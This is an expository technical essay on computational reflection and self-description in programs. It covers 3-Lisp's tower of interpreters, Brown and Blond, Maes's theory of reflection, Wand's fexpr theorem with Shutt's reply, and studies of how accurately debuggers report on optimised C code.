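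Moving down is riskier than moving up. Des Rivières warns that a user's code may have modified a higher level in a way that should take effect much later, for example by changing its continuation. An implementation that discarded the higher level would then give the wrong result, so it must save the continuation each time it moves down, even though the saved continuation is usually the standard one.

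According to Smith's 1984 paper, the complete implementation takes about 50 lines of 2-Lisp. Des Rivières and Smith (1984) published their paper on this implementation under the same title as the drafts. The older program from the thesis also creates levels on demand, and it still runs with a small set of changes. A programmer retyped about 2,000 lines of it from the thesis's appendix for *3-lisp*.

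### Why the description should match the program

Maes gives the general argument for trusting reports like BOUND's. In what she calls procedural reflection, the interpretation process that runs a program is also the program's representation of itself. Systems usually have to keep their description consistent with their behaviour, but here the two cannot become inconsistent because one structure serves as both.

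When the interpreter needs the value of x, NORMALISE searches the environment for it. BOUND searches the same environment, so if BOUND finds no entry for x, NORMALISE would also find none, and an attempt to use x at that moment would fail. BOUND's report is true because BOUND reads the environment that determines whether the program can use x. Similarly, the continuation that `scheme-catch` receives is what will carry out the rest of the program.

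Maes contrasts procedural reflection with declarative reflection, in which a system's self-representation is a set of statements about it, for example that its reasoning must finish within a certain time. The interpreter would then have to find a way of working that makes the statements true, and Maes considers it an open question how far anyone can build such systems. Procedural reflection avoids this difficulty, but the same structure has to be both a convenient description to reason about and an efficient way to run the program, and these aims often conflict.

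The guarantee covers what a reflective procedure receives, but not what it outputs. If a programmer swaps `'$T` and `'$F` in the definition of BOUND, the procedure will still receive the correct environment but give the wrong answer every time. A program can also save BOUND's answer and print it after the situation has changed. 3-Lisp therefore permits both the altered reading and the stale copy from the counter example.

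The guarantee also covers only the program's own structures, not whether a variable named `served` really counts the requests served. Smith intended a fourth dialect to cover the relation between a program's data and the outside world, but he never completed it.

Maes points out that reflection makes a system's workings more explicit to the system itself but can make them less clear to its users, because the text of a program no longer determines how the machine will run it. For example, a reflective procedure can run part of a program in a modified environment where BOUND refers to a different procedure that always returns `$T`. Someone who has checked Smith's definition of BOUND and sees `(BOUND x)` in the program would have no reason to doubt the answer. To rely on it, they would also have to check every reflective procedure that could have affected the call.

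### The second interpreter

Any working version of 3-Lisp has two representations, although Maes's argument assumes only one. An infinite stack of interpreters can't run on its own, so another program must do the actual work. Agreement is automatic within the stack, but it doesn't extend to this second interpreter, which is usually written in another language. Maes acknowledges the second interpreter and says that someone must guarantee that it behaves the same way as the circular one.

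How much this matters depends on what a program reports. In des Rivières's implementation, BOUND receives the same environment that the second interpreter searches for the values of variables, so BOUND's report is still a direct reading of something that controls the program.

A report based on the continuation is less direct. The implementation represents a continuation as a 3-Lisp procedure, whose text is the relevant part of the standard interpreter. A program can read that text to find out what will happen next. But to carry out a standard continuation, the implementation identifies which kind it is and runs a separate, handwritten equivalent. If the handwritten version contains a mistake, a program could read its continuation correctly and still describe its next step wrongly.

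The higher levels are even further removed from the machine. Before a program calls its first reflective procedure, level 2's continuation does not exist anywhere in memory. The implementation creates it on request, to match what the definition of 3-Lisp requires. A program that reports this continuation is describing a virtual interpreter, which exists only in the sense that another program behaves as if it did. The report is true as long as that other program imitates the interpreter correctly.

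The imitation has been wrong before. In *Computational Reflections*, Smith credits des Rivières with finding and repairing a bug in the 3-Lisp implementation printed in the thesis. Until the repair, anyone who trusted that implementation because of the argument about a single representation was relying on an inexact match.

A proof of correctness would close the gap, but Smith's 1984 paper left it to later work. Such a proof needs a precise mathematical definition of the infinite tower, separate from any implementation, and Smith had not yet worked out the equations. He warned against deriving them from the implementation's behaviour, because the implementation would then trivially satisfy them, bugs included. Wand and Friedman later observed that existing models of the tower either presupposed reflection or were "extremely operational", and looked for a mathematical account of their own.

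Des Rivières gives conditions that a reader can check by inspecting the code. For instance, the implementation's procedures call one another only in final position, and they never end up inside a user's data. This is useful evidence, but his 1984 draft simplifies the problem. It leaves out memory layout, error handling, and input and output, and it treats 3-Lisp as if it had no operations that overwrite existing structures. He refers readers to the language's reference manual for a version that handles the full language.

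Programmers often want a description of a virtual interpreter. Smith chose Lisp partly so that programs could reflect on Lisp itself and ignore the hardware underneath. A debugger that reads stack frames depends on the details of one implementation, whereas a 3-Lisp program that inspects its continuation should get an equivalent result on every correct implementation. The virtual description is the right one for working out what a program will do next, but it doesn't help explain why a particular computer is running slowly. Optimising compilers rearrange a program before running it, which widens the gap between the virtual description and what the hardware does.

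### What 3-Lisp absorbs

Even a perfect implementation would let a 3-Lisp program report on only some of its own workings, because the language exposes the environment and the continuation as data, but not other parts of the machinery.

| Part of the system | What a 3-Lisp program can get |
|---|---|
| Environment | The full record of variables and their values |
| Continuation | A procedure that carries out the remaining work |
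| Built-in operations | Their results, but no account of how they work |
| Structural field (all the data structures in memory) | Individual structures, but no object representing the whole |
| Error handling, input and output, garbage collection | No account of how the interpreter manages them |
| The agency that runs everything | Nothing |

Addition shows what it means to absorb a built-in operation. When the level 1 interpreter has to add 2 and 3, its code applies the addition procedure. Level 2 then has to carry out the addition, which it does by applying the same procedure, and this passes the task to level 3, and so on. Smith imagines a lightning bolt descending from the top of the tower to perform each primitive action, although the tower has no top. In practice, the second interpreter simply adds the numbers. A 3-Lisp program can correctly report that it is about to add 2 and 3, but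 at every level its account of itself explains addition only by using addition. Des Rivières counts about 35 operations that are absorbed in this way.

The *structural field* is Smith's name for all the lists, numerals, procedures and other structures inside the machine. A program can examine any of these that it has access to. But the interpreter does not pass the field from one procedure to the next, as it does with the environment, so a reflective procedure never receives a snapshot of the whole field to save and compare with a later one. Smith notes that a designer could make the field explicit by adding it to the inputs. He also says that 3-Lisp partly absorbs the global environment, which holds the standard procedures and the user's top-level definitions.

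3-Lisp's most complete omission is what Smith calls the anima or agency, the activity that makes a program run. An environment and a continuation describe the state of a process, but neither is the process itself. Smith could not give programs a way to refer to the process because, as he says, he had no theory of what a process is. A 3-Lisp program therefore cannot determine whether many interpreters are running above it or one interpreter is moving between levels.

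Most of these omissions were deliberate. BOUND needs only the environment, and Smith suggests that a more flexible dialect could let each reflective procedure specify which parts of the state it receives. He also describes the opposite choice, a reflective language whose account of itself leaves the continuation implicit. Such a language could still have a correct version of BOUND, but `scheme-catch` could not redirect the rest of the computation.

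## Brown and Blond, and what cannot be turned into data

In 1984, Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand showed that much of what 3-Lisp offers does not need an endless stack of interpreters. Their model has a single interpreter and led to a small Lisp dialect called Brown. Like a 3-Lisp program, a Brown program can receive its interpreter's environment and continuation, but it can only use them, not read them. This limits which questions a program can answer about itself, though enabling it to answer more has a drawback.

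### Emptying and refilling three registers

Brown's interpreter keeps its state in three registers, which hold the current expression, the environment and the continuation. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes the 1984 model as a pair of operations on these registers. One operation reifies their contents, which means it passes them to the program as data. The other installs three pieces of data in the registers, and the interpreter continues from there. Wand and Friedman call this second operation "reflection", a narrower use of the word than Smith's.

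A Brown programmer reifies the registers with a *reifying procedure*, which the built-in function `make-reifier` creates, and refills them with a built-in function called `meaning`. This example, adapted from one of Wand and Friedman's, uses both:

```
(set! add-constant
  (make-reifier
    (lambda (e r k)
      (meaning (car e) r
        (lambda (n) (k (+ n (car (cdr e)))))))))
```

Suppose x is 4 and the program reaches `(add-constant x 3)`. Then `e` receives the list of unevaluated arguments, `(x 3)`, `r` receives the environment, and `k` receives the continuation. In Lisp, `(car e)` is the first item of a list and `(car (cdr e))` is the second, so `meaning` gets the expression x, the same environment, and a new continuation that adds 3 to the value it receives and passes the sum to `k`. The interpreter looks up x and finds 4, so the call returns 7.

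Write `run(e, r, k)` for the interpreter working on expression e with environment r and continuation k. Let f be a reifying procedure with body b, defined in environment r0. The rules of the 1984 model are then

```
reify:      run((f a1 ... an), r, k)   =  run(b, r0 + {e: (a1 ... an), r: r^, k: k^}, k0)
reinstall:  run((meaning x y z), r, k) =  run(X, Y, Z)
```

The mark `^` shows that the interpreter has packaged a register's contents as a Brown value. X, Y and Z are the values of x, y and z with the packaging removed.

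Both rules have a defect. In the first, nothing determines k0, the continuation of the body b, so the model doesn't specify what happens if b finishes without calling `k` or `meaning`. In the second, k appears on the left but not on the right, so if a program evaluates `(+ 1 (meaning x y z))`, the interpreter discards the pending addition. A program reporting its remaining work would have no true answer in the first case, and in the second it would have lost work that its text calls for.

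### The metacontinuation

To repair the rules, Wand and Friedman added a fourth component, the *metacontinuation*, which represents the state of all the interpreters above the one that is running. It is in effect a list of continuations. The first item belongs to the level directly above, the next item to the level above that, and so on. If `up : m` is a list whose first item is `up` and whose remainder is `m`, the rules become

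```
reify:      run((f a1 ... an), r, k, up : m)
              =  run(b, r0 + {e: (a1 ... an), r: r^, k: k^}, up, m)

reinstall:  run((meaning x y z), r, k, m)
              =  run(X, Y, Z, k : m)
```

Reifying takes a continuation off the front of the list and uses it to run the body. Reinstalling puts the current continuation onto the front. This leaves nothing arbitrary, and the pending addition in `(+ 1 (meaning x y z))` stays on the list until the lower level finishes.

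The list has no end, but the model generates each item only when a program needs it. Wand and Friedman wrote the model in Scheme, another Lisp dialect. The continuation of an untouched level is a loop that prints a value, shows a prompt with the level's number, and waits for the user to type.

Des Rivières's implementation of 3-Lisp also created levels on demand, but it was one particular program. Wand and Friedman wanted a mathematical definition of the tower that did not use reflection to explain reflection and that people could check implementations against. Demers and Malenfant judge that Brown gave the field much insight but fell short of a full mathematical account.

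### A short session

The one-line reifying procedures `quote` and `jump` show how the list is used. `quote` has the body `(k (car e))`, which passes its unevaluated argument to the continuation. `jump` has the body `(car e)`, which returns the argument and ignores the continuation. In the session below, the user types what follows each arrow, and Brown prints the lines with a double colon.

```
0-> (quote foo)
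0:: foo
0-> (jump foo)
1:: foo
1-> (jump bar)
2:: bar
```

Let L0, L1 and L2 be the loops at levels 0, 1 and 2. The first two commands change the interpreter's state as follows.

| Moment | Continuation in use | Metacontinuation |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 waits for input | L0 | L1, L2, L3, ... |
| The body of `quote` starts | L1 | L2, L3, ... |
| The body calls `k` on foo | L0 | L1, L2, L3, ... |
| The body of `jump` starts | L1 | L2, L3, ... |
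| The body returns foo | L1 | L2, L3, ... |

When `quote` calls `k`, Brown puts L1 back on the list and resumes level 0. `jump` never calls `k`, so its value goes to L1, and the user is now typing to the interpreter that had been running the program.

Des Rivières sent Wand and Friedman a less obvious example. In it, `call/cc` passes the current continuation to a function, `cons` joins two values into a pair, and `exit` leaves the current level with a value, much as `jump` does.

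```
0-> (call/cc (lambda (k) (cons (k '2) (k '3))))
0:: 2
0-> (exit 'foo)
0:: 3
0-> (exit 'bar)
0:: (foo . bar)
```

Level 1 runs `cons`. To get the first half of the pair, it calls `k` on 2, which sends 2 to the loop at level 0. The loop prints 2 and waits for input, while the half-finished pair goes onto the metacontinuation. When the user types `(exit 'foo)`, foo goes to the first item on the metacontinuation, which is the half-finished pair. The same thing happens with 3 and bar, so the finished pair contains foo and bar.

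Suppose the user calls a reifying procedure just after Brown prints `0:: 2`, to find out what the program still has to do. The procedure receives L0, which only prints a value and waits for input. A report based on L0 would be true of level 0 but would omit the unfinished pair. To find the pair, the program has to call a second reifying procedure inside the first, and this second procedure receives the continuation one level up. A Brown program cannot receive the metacontinuation itself as data, so it can examine the levels above it one at a time but never the whole list.

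Brown therefore absorbs the component used to explain its tower. Wand and Friedman looked for a definition without that component, partly because Smith's approach favours systems in which a program can reify every component. In the obvious candidate, each interpreter calls the one below it and waits for the answer. But in all the standard mathematical models, the formula for the resulting infinite tower means the same as a program that runs forever and produces nothing.

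### State that a program can use but not read

The packaged environment `r` is a procedure. If a program calls it with a name, it returns the *cell* for that name, the place in memory that holds the name's value. The program can read the cell or put a new value in it, and the interpreter uses the same cell, so the causal connection runs both ways. But the program cannot look inside `r`. It can check whether any name it supplies has a value, but it cannot list every name that has one.

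Even looking up a name can change Brown's global environment. If the name has no cell there, the environment adds one and fills it with the marker `UNASSIGNED`. A test like Smith's BOUND would still give the right answer, because the interpreter checks for that marker before it reports an unbound name.

The packaged continuation `k` is also a procedure. A program that interrupts `(+ 2 (* 3 x))` just after the multiplication can pass a number to `k`, but it cannot read `k` to find out that an addition comes next. It can only run the remaining work and observe what happens, which is a poor way to inspect it because running it may print something, change a variable or wait for the user.

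In 3-Lisp the continuation is a *closure*, a procedure stored together with the environment in which it was defined, and a program can take closures apart and read their text. Smith thought this level of detail was too fine. If one implementer names an interpreter variable `env` and another names it `environment`, a program that prints the name will give different results on the two systems. Smith pointed out that any change to the interpreter's text, even renaming a variable, strictly speaking produces a different language.

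Wand and Friedman deliberately restricted access to avoid this. A program can learn only how the procedures `r` and `k` behave, so reports about them should be the same on every correct implementation of Brown. However, the restriction fails if a programmer applies `make-reifier` twice to the same procedure, because that procedure then receives the three names that Brown uses internally to pass the registers, and can print them.

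Demers and Malenfant distinguish a *first-class* value, which a program can store in a variable, pass to a procedure and return as a result, from a *reified* one, which the program can also inspect and modify. By this standard, Brown makes the environment and the continuation first-class but only partly reifies them, although Demers and Malenfant also call what Brown programs receive reifications. This looser usage is the common one, but it obscures a difference that matters for self-reports, because a program that can use part of its state may still be unable to describe it.

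Deciding whether to have a tower is also separate from deciding how much to open up. In *Reification without Evaluation*, Bawden (1988) built an infinite tower whose mechanism is entirely separate from the part that evaluates expressions. This avoids many of the difficulties of earlier languages, and the tower works without treating continuations as objects of a higher level.

### Keeping the levels apart

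All of Brown's levels share one global environment. This is convenient, because a user who jumps to level 1 can still call `jump` there, but it also means that a program can make the routine inspecting it go wrong. A reifying procedure has its own arguments, but it shares the names of built-in functions with every other level. If a program at level 0 redefines `car`, then `quote`, whose body runs at level 1 and calls `car`, starts returning something different.

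Olivier Danvy and Karoline Malmkjær designed a successor called Blond, presented in *Intensions and Extensions in a Reflective Tower* (1988). Demers and Malenfant report that Blond corrected a flaw in Brown's treatment of environments. In Blond, each level has its own environment and continuation, so a definition made at one level does not silently alter the levels above.

Blond also distinguishes two kinds of continuation. Calling a *pushy* continuation saves the caller's unfinished work on the metacontinuation and returns to it later, while calling a *jumpy* one discards that work. Brown's continuations are pushy, which is why the user could finish the pair of foo and bar. If `k` were jumpy, the call `(k '2)` would print 2 and never finish the pair.

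The distinction affects what a program can truthfully report about its future. "After this call, I will build a pair" is true if `k` is pushy and the lower level eventually exits, and false if `k` is jumpy. Smith's word "continuation" covers both cases, as does the description "everything the program still has to do", so a program needs Blond's terms to say whether it is about to push or jump.

### Three true accounts of the same Lisp

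A program can describe itself only in the terms of the account its designer gave it. Smith called this *theory relativity*, and Maes illustrates it with three metacircular interpreters for Lisp.

The shortest one is a single call to Lisp's built-in evaluator:

```
(define meta-circular-interpreter-1 (expr &optional env cont)
  (eval expr env cont))
```

A program with this account has terms for the interpreter as a whole, the expression, the environment and the continuation, but none for anything that happens inside `eval`. It can report on its remaining work and make the interpreter do something extra before and after each evaluation, such as printing a record.

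Another interpreter replaces that single call with a list of cases. It returns a number unchanged, looks up a name in the environment, strips the quotation from a quoted expression, and so on. For a call to a user-defined function, it builds a new environment and evaluates the function's body there. A program with this account can answer questions about how its interpreter treats each type of expression.

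Suppose a function `add-x` takes y and returns x + y, and a program calls `(add-x 1)` from a place where x is 4. Maes's interpreter runs the function's body in an environment that contains only the function's own arguments, so x has no value there and the call fails. She shows that a program can change this rule by substituting a routine that adds the caller's variables to the environment, so that the call returns 5. A program with the one-line account can neither state this rule nor change it, but it does have a term for its remaining work, which the list of cases leaves implicit.

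The longest interpreter describes Lisp as a machine that saves registers, restores them and jumps between labelled instructions. It is useful for answering questions about time and memory, such as how many saved values have piled up. The list of cases makes it obvious that evaluating an expression means evaluating its parts, but here that structure appears only as a pattern of saves and jumps.

| Account | A question it can answer | What it leaves implicit |
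|---|---|---|
| One call to `eval` | What remains to be done after this step? | How each type of expression works |
| A list of cases | Which variables can a function's body use? | The continuation |
| A register machine | How much memory is the pending work taking up? | The recursive structure of evaluation |

All three are accurate accounts of Lisp, so a program that uses any one of them can give reports that are true and grounded but don't help the person asking. For example, someone who wants to know why a program ran out of memory will learn little from correct statements about how it treats quoted expressions.

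A designer could supply all three accounts at once, but would lose some of the guarantee that made 3-Lisp's reports trustworthy. That guarantee depends on one structure both running the program and describing it, and only one of the three interpreters can run the program. The other two would be separate descriptions that someone would have to keep consistent with the running interpreter.

During a run, moving from a lower-level account of a program to a higher-level one is harder than moving down. Rideau (2026), in *Climbing Up the Semantic Tower*, treats software as a stack of levels, each implementing the more abstract one above it, and observes that most existing systems let a running program go only further down. Going down is easier because the implementation already translates Lisp operations into register operations. Going up means finding the Lisp state that the register contents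 represent, and in the middle of an operation there may be no such state. Rideau's protocol relies on a generalised notion of *safe points*, at which an observer can describe the computation at a higher level than the one it runs on.

### The part that always stays implicit

Maes gives two reasons why no account of a system covers everything. A representation never contains complete information about the thing it represents, and a system can modify itself only so far before it stops running. Some kernel of the system stays implicit, and she links this kernel to the problem of bootstrapping, in which a system needs a working part before it can build the rest.

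Designers can shrink the kernel considerably. In most Lisps, `if`, `quote`, `set!` (which changes a variable) and `lambda` are fixed parts of the interpreter. Wand and Friedman define all four inside Brown as reifying procedures. Their `if`, for example, evaluates the condition and then evaluates only the branch that the result selects.

The hardest case was `lambda`, because the natural definition of `lambda` uses `lambda`. Wand and Friedman removed this circularity with a standard technique from logic that builds any function out of two fixed ones, called S and K. The resulting definition contains several hundred S's and K's, but it works, and a Brown program can treat `lambda` as an ordinary value and give it another name.

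The remaining language consists of names, procedure calls and a few built-in functions, including `meaning` and `make-reifier`. A Brown program can fully describe `if` in terms of `meaning`, but it cannot inspect the Scheme code that implements `meaning`. Wand and Friedman's description of the interpreter's state also leaves out the *store*, which records the contents of memory and the condition of the input and output devices.

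### Full access to code and its price

Brown hides the structure of the environment and the continuation but provides the expression as a plain list, which the program can examine in full. Lisp had long had procedures, called *fexprs*, that receive their arguments unevaluated. A reifying procedure is a fexpr that also receives the continuation. In *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial*, Wand (1998) proved that this kind of access severely limits the general claims anyone can make about programs.

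Programmers and compilers constantly replace one expression with another that does the same job, such as `(+ 2 2)` with 4. The replacement is safe in every program only if no program behaves differently as a result. To state this exactly, let a context C be a program with a hole in it, and let C[S] be the program with expression S in the hole. Two expressions S and T are *contextually equivalent* when

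```
for every context C:   C[S] finishes with a value  exactly when  C[T] finishes with a value
```

Comparing only whether programs finish is enough to detect any visible difference between them, because a context can respond to that difference by looping forever in one case and stopping in the other.

Wand's theorem concerns a small language with variables, procedures, procedure calls, fexprs and `eval`, which runs code that the program holds as data. In this language, two expressions are contextually equivalent only if they are identical except for the names of the variables their procedures introduce.

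In Lisp, a fexpr can distinguish `(+ 2 2)` from 4, even though they have the same value, because it receives its argument unevaluated. Suppose a fexpr loops forever if its argument is a list and stops otherwise. It never finishes on `(+ 2 2)`, which is a list of three items, but it stops on 4.

The general proof needs a way to examine any expression. In Wand's language, a fexpr receives its argument in an encoded form that accepts five procedures, one for each type of expression. The encoded argument calls the procedure for its own type and passes it the encoded parts. To tell two expressions apart, a context searches them from the top for the first place where they differ in type, then supplies a procedure that stops for one type and a procedure that loops for the other. If the expressions differ only in which outside variable they mention, the context can first replace the two variables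 with expressions that differ in type.

A fexpr cannot detect when a procedure's own variable is renamed, because the encoding represents that variable with a variable of its own, so there is no name to read. Brown and 3-Lisp represent code as lists of symbols, so a program in either language can detect even a change of name.

None of this makes self-reports less accurate. A program in Wand's language can report on its own text in any level of detail, and the report changes whenever the text does. But this makes it harder to change the program's text while keeping its behaviour the same, because some program could report the difference.

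### Shutt's reply

Wand suggested that "one needs to find weaker reflection principles" to get more useful theories. John Shutt argued in his doctoral dissertation, *Fexprs as the basis of Lisp function application* (2010), that the result depends on what programs can inspect and on how the mathematics marks code due to run.

Ordinary quotation shows that it matters when code is separated from data. A program can contain `(quote (+ 1 2))`, which treats `(+ 1 2)` as data, without making every expression distinguishable. *Explicit evaluation* (2013), a later essay on Wand's theorem, explains that traditional Lisp fixes the meaning of `quote` before the program runs. A preprocessor can therefore replace the quoted expression with instructions that build the list from its separate symbols, leaving only code. The essay credits the computer scientist Albert Meyer with noticing this by 1986. A preprocessor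 can't do the same with fexprs, because code and data are separated only while the program runs. In `(f (+ 1 2))`, the interpreter must evaluate `f` to determine whether `(+ 1 2)` is code to run or data to pass on.

Shutt's solution was to reverse the usual convention. Lisp theorists had assumed that an expression will run unless something marks it as data. Shutt assumes that an expression is data unless something marks it for evaluation. If e is an environment in which + has its usual meaning, then

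```
(+ 2 2)              is data, and no other piece of data can always replace it
[eval (+ 2 2) e]     is a scheduled evaluation, and 4 can always replace it
```

The second replacement is safe because a fexpr can't read the text inside a scheduled evaluation, and no surrounding code can stop the evaluation. The square brackets are part of the mathematics, not the programming language, so nobody can type them into a program.

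Shutt also designed a Lisp dialect called Kernel, in which every ordinary procedure consists of a fexpr inside a wrapper that evaluates the arguments first. Kernel programs can take apart lists and symbols, but not environments or user-defined procedures. Suppose one procedure doubles a number by multiplying it by 2 and another by adding it to itself. A fexpr that receives their texts can distinguish them. Once Kernel has turned the texts into procedures, a program can only call them, and they return the same results. In 3-Lisp, a program could inspect the two closures and find the difference.

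Wand's theorem still holds. *Explicit evaluation* concedes that every equivalence between expressions a programmer can type is still trivial, and Shutt attributes the apparent conflict to different definitions. He adds a mark for expressions that are due to run, and the resulting system has useful equations even for Wand's own language, in which programs can inspect every expression. These equations hold between marked expressions, which Wand's definition leaves out.

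The designer of a system that reports on itself needs to know which parts of its code the system can read as text. A compiler may simplify any part that is guaranteed never to be read this way. If the program might read a part, the compiler has to either leave it unchanged or keep the original text beside the simplified version. In the second case, the program reads a description of code that the machine no longer runs.

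## Debuggers for optimised code, where description and program are separate

Most compiled programs no longer match their source code, because the compiler rearranges the code to make it run faster. A debugger still has to describe the running program in terms of that source code.

Smith called stack frames always true, and they remain true in optimised programs because the machine still uses them to run the process. But a frame contains only addresses and numbers, and a programmer who asks for the value of `y` is asking about a variable in the source code. The debugger has to translate the frame into an answer, and the machine doesn't use that translation for anything.

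Turning optimisation off removes most of the difficulty, but that isn't always possible. Stinnett and Kell (2026), in *Debugging Debugging Information using Dynamic Call Trees*, note that some games are unusably slow without optimisation, the Linux kernel doesn't compile without it, and some bugs appear only in the optimised version.

### A loop that disappears

In *Testing debug info of optimised programs*, Stinnett and Kell use this small function, written in C:

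```
int example(int n) {
    int x = n * 2;
    int y = 0;
    for (unsigned int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        y += x + 4 + n;
    }
    return y;
}
```

The function sets x to twice n and y to 0. The loop then runs n times, adding x + 4 + n to y on each pass. If n is 5, each pass adds 10 + 4 + 5 = 19, so y takes the values 0, 19, 38, 57, 76 and 95, and the function returns 95.

Every pass of the loop adds the same amount, 3n + 4, so the result is n(3n + 4). Clang, an open-source C compiler, replaces the loop with code that multiplies 3n + 4 by n − 1, then adds 3n + 4.

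| What the machine computes | Value when n is 5 |
|---|---|
| n − 1 | 4 |
| 3n | 15 |
| 3n + 4 | 19 |
| (3n + 4)(n − 1) | 76 |
| 3n again | 15 |
| 3n + (3n + 4)(n − 1) | 91 |
| The previous result + 4 | 95 |

Suppose a programmer wants to see y after two passes. In the source code, y is 38 at that point, but the machine never computes 38 and keeps no loop counter to show how many passes have gone by. It does compute 76, which y would equal after four passes, but only as a step in a multiplication. The debugger can therefore read every register correctly and still not find the value the programmer wants.

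When GDB, a widely used debugger, has no value for a variable, it prints `<optimized out>`, which is unhelpful but true. A debugger can also print a wrong number or highlight the wrong line. In the code that Clang 13 generated for this function, Stinnett and Kell found that y was unavailable at 4 of the 17 instructions, and that the compiler had matched 6 of the 17 to the wrong source lines.

### The compiler's record of what it did

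The translation depends on *debug information*, a set of tables that the compiler writes alongside the machine code, often in a format called DWARF. One table matches instructions to source lines, and other entries show where to find each variable. In unoptimised code, each variable stays in one place in memory. *GCC gOlogy*, a study of the other main open-source C compiler, GCC, explains that an optimised program may move a variable from one register to another, then to the stack. DWARF therefore allows a list of locations for each variable, each valid for a certain range of instructions.

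DWARF can even describe a variable that the machine doesn't store. If a variable is always zero, its entry can simply give the constant 0. Or suppose the source code uses a counter i to step through an array of four-byte numbers, but the compiled loop keeps only p, the address of the current number. The entry can give the debugger a formula:

```
i = (p - address of the first number) / 4
```

Each optimisation has to update the tables to match its changes to the code. If one fails to, the program still runs correctly, because the machine never reads the tables. The error can go unnoticed until someone needs the tables, whereas a damaged stack frame is likely to crash the program.

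*Where Did My Variable Go?* (Assaiante and Di Luna, 2022) gives an example from GCC. A short program sets a variable j to 0 inside a loop and later multiplies it by another variable. The product is always 0, so GCC drops j from the machine code. GCC should have recorded the constant in the debug information, but it left the entry empty, and GDB showed j as optimised out. Moving the assignment before the main loop left the machine code unchanged, but GDB could then show j's value.

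### Statements about a system that runs without them

In Maes's terms, debug information is closer to declarative reflection than to 3-Lisp's procedural reflection, because it consists of statements about the program and is not used to run it. A typical entry records that the variable y is in a certain register while the machine runs a certain range of instructions.

Debug information has to match the program, whereas Maes's interpreter would have to make the statements true. Stinnett and Kell note that compiler developers consider it a bug if asking for debug information changes the machine code. The tables therefore don't affect the program, and compiler developers have to write separate code for each optimisation to update the tables to match it.

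FOL, a system for constructing formal proofs that Richard Weyhrauch described in 1980, is an early design that combines statements with direct access. Users write axioms, but they can also attach a program to a symbol, which is called *semantic attachment*. If a user attaches Lisp's addition routine to the symbol +, FOL can find that 2 + 3 is 5 by running the routine instead of deriving it from the axioms. FOL can also hold a theory about its own proofs. If the user attaches that theory's symbols to the data structures that store FOL's proofs, FOL can check a statement about a proof by inspecting the proof.

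Maes places FOL between procedural and declarative reflection. Semantic attachment makes FOL's self-representation accurate, and a separate set of rules carries conclusions about a theory back into that theory, where they affect what FOL proves next. She adds that it is much harder to prove that the two mechanisms together keep the self-representation and the system consistent. Attachment also depends on someone choosing the right program. If a user attached subtraction to +, FOL would compute −1 for 2 + 3 while its axioms still implied 5.

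### How often debuggers are wrong

Di Luna, Italiano and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Debugging the Debuggers?*, generated random C programs and compiled each one with and without optimisation. They then stepped through both versions in a debugger and used the unoptimised version to check the optimised one. Each of these counts as an error:

- The debugger stops at a line that the unoptimised program never reaches.
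- At some line, the debugger's list of calls in progress includes a function that is never on the list at that line in the unoptimised program.
- A variable is visible at a line where it should be out of scope.
- A function's parameter has a value that it never has in the unoptimised program.

The method led to 34 bug reports. Of these, 23 concerned the LLVM project's compiler Clang and debugger LLDB, 8 concerned GCC and GDB, and 3 concerned Rust's tools. Developers had confirmed 22 of the bugs and fixed 14 when the paper appeared. In one program, the debugger showed a parameter as −1 when its value was 1. In another, LLDB listed a variable called k among the functions in progress.

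A single bug can cause many false reports. Di Luna and colleagues compiled 1,000 test programs with an April 2020 version of Clang, at its debugging-friendly setting, and found 1,956 errors. Three bugs caused 1,941 of them. By late June, after LLVM's developers had fixed 14 of the reported bugs, the same programs produced 7 errors. Many of the bugs were years old, and about half of those in Clang were already present in a version from 2017.

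A debugger can pass these checks and still be wrong. Stinnett and Kell point out that the check on calls in progress would accept an empty list, or a correct list in reverse order. Another method adds print instructions to a program and compares their output with the values the debugger shows. Li, Ding and colleagues used this method in *Debugging Information Validation* to find 47 bugs in GCC, 42 in LLVM and 2 in Rust. But printing a variable forces the compiler to keep its value, so the method is poorly suited to finding missing values.

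### How often the answer is missing

Missing values that a debugger ought to show are harder to count. Comparison with the unoptimised program isn't enough to identify them, because that program has every value, including those that can't be recovered from the optimised one. Assaiante and Di Luna instead looked for cases where the value should have been easy to provide. They compiled 1,000 random programs at several optimisation settings and counted violations of three expectations.

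| Expectation | Violations in Clang | Violations in GCC |
|---|---|---|
| If a program passes a variable to a function that the compiler can't see into, the variable is visible at the call | 84 | 282 |
| If a line stores a result in global memory, the constants and unalterable variables that go into the result are visible there | 885 | 227 |
| Once a function has assigned a variable, the variable doesn't become easier to see later without a new assignment | 121 | 134 |

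For each expectation, about 85% of the programs had no violations under GCC. Assaiante and Di Luna reported 38 issues to developers, who had confirmed 24 by the time the paper appeared. A fix to one routine shared by many of GCC's optimisations reduced violations of the first expectation from 282 to 131.

These figures come from random programs, which are a poor guide to real ones. *Towards Threading the Needle of Debuggable Optimized Binaries* (Assaiante, 2026) shows that measurements on the two kinds of program differ. It also presents DebugTuner, a tool that switches off a compiler's optimisations one at a time and measures how much debug information each one removes. *Constructing Debug-Friendly Optimization Pipelines from Individual Pass Evaluation*, a discussion on LLVM's developer forum, gives later results for a 2026 version of Clang. The table compares optimised programs with unoptimised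 ones. O1 and O2 are ordinary optimisation settings, and Og is meant for debugging.

| Setting | Lines where the debugger can stop | Variables with a value at those lines | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 64% | 81% | 51% |
| Og | 65% | 88% | 57% |
| O2 | 61% | 78% | 48% |

A programmer debugging at O2 therefore gets about half of what an unoptimised build provides. In this version, Og differs from O1 only in keeping variables' values for longer, which makes programs about 2% slower. Also switching off five optimisations raises Og's combined score by a further 11% and makes programs another 4% slower.

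The most damaging optimisation is *inlining*, in which the compiler copies a function's body into the place that calls it. The machine then makes no call and creates no stack frame for the function. Much of the damage is indirect, because inlining brings together code that later optimisations can mix up. Stinnett and Kell give an example in which the compiler has inlined function B into function A, and six consecutive instructions belong to A, B, B, A, B and A. The program may have called B once, with A's instructions mixed in, or twice, or more often if the compiler merged several calls. DWARF cannot record which of these happened.

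Stinnett and Kell recorded every call and return in optimised and unoptimised runs of real programs, including the version-control system Git and the video converter FFmpeg, to find out how much of the loss was due to compiler bugs. They sorted the differences into 14 categories and attributed 4 to compiler bugs. The other 10 came from limits of DWARF or from the way compilers usually use it. In FFmpeg, for example, one function calls another twice with the same arguments, and the compiler can merge the two calls into one. A programmer who sets a breakpoint in the called function would then expect the program to stop there twice, but it stops once.

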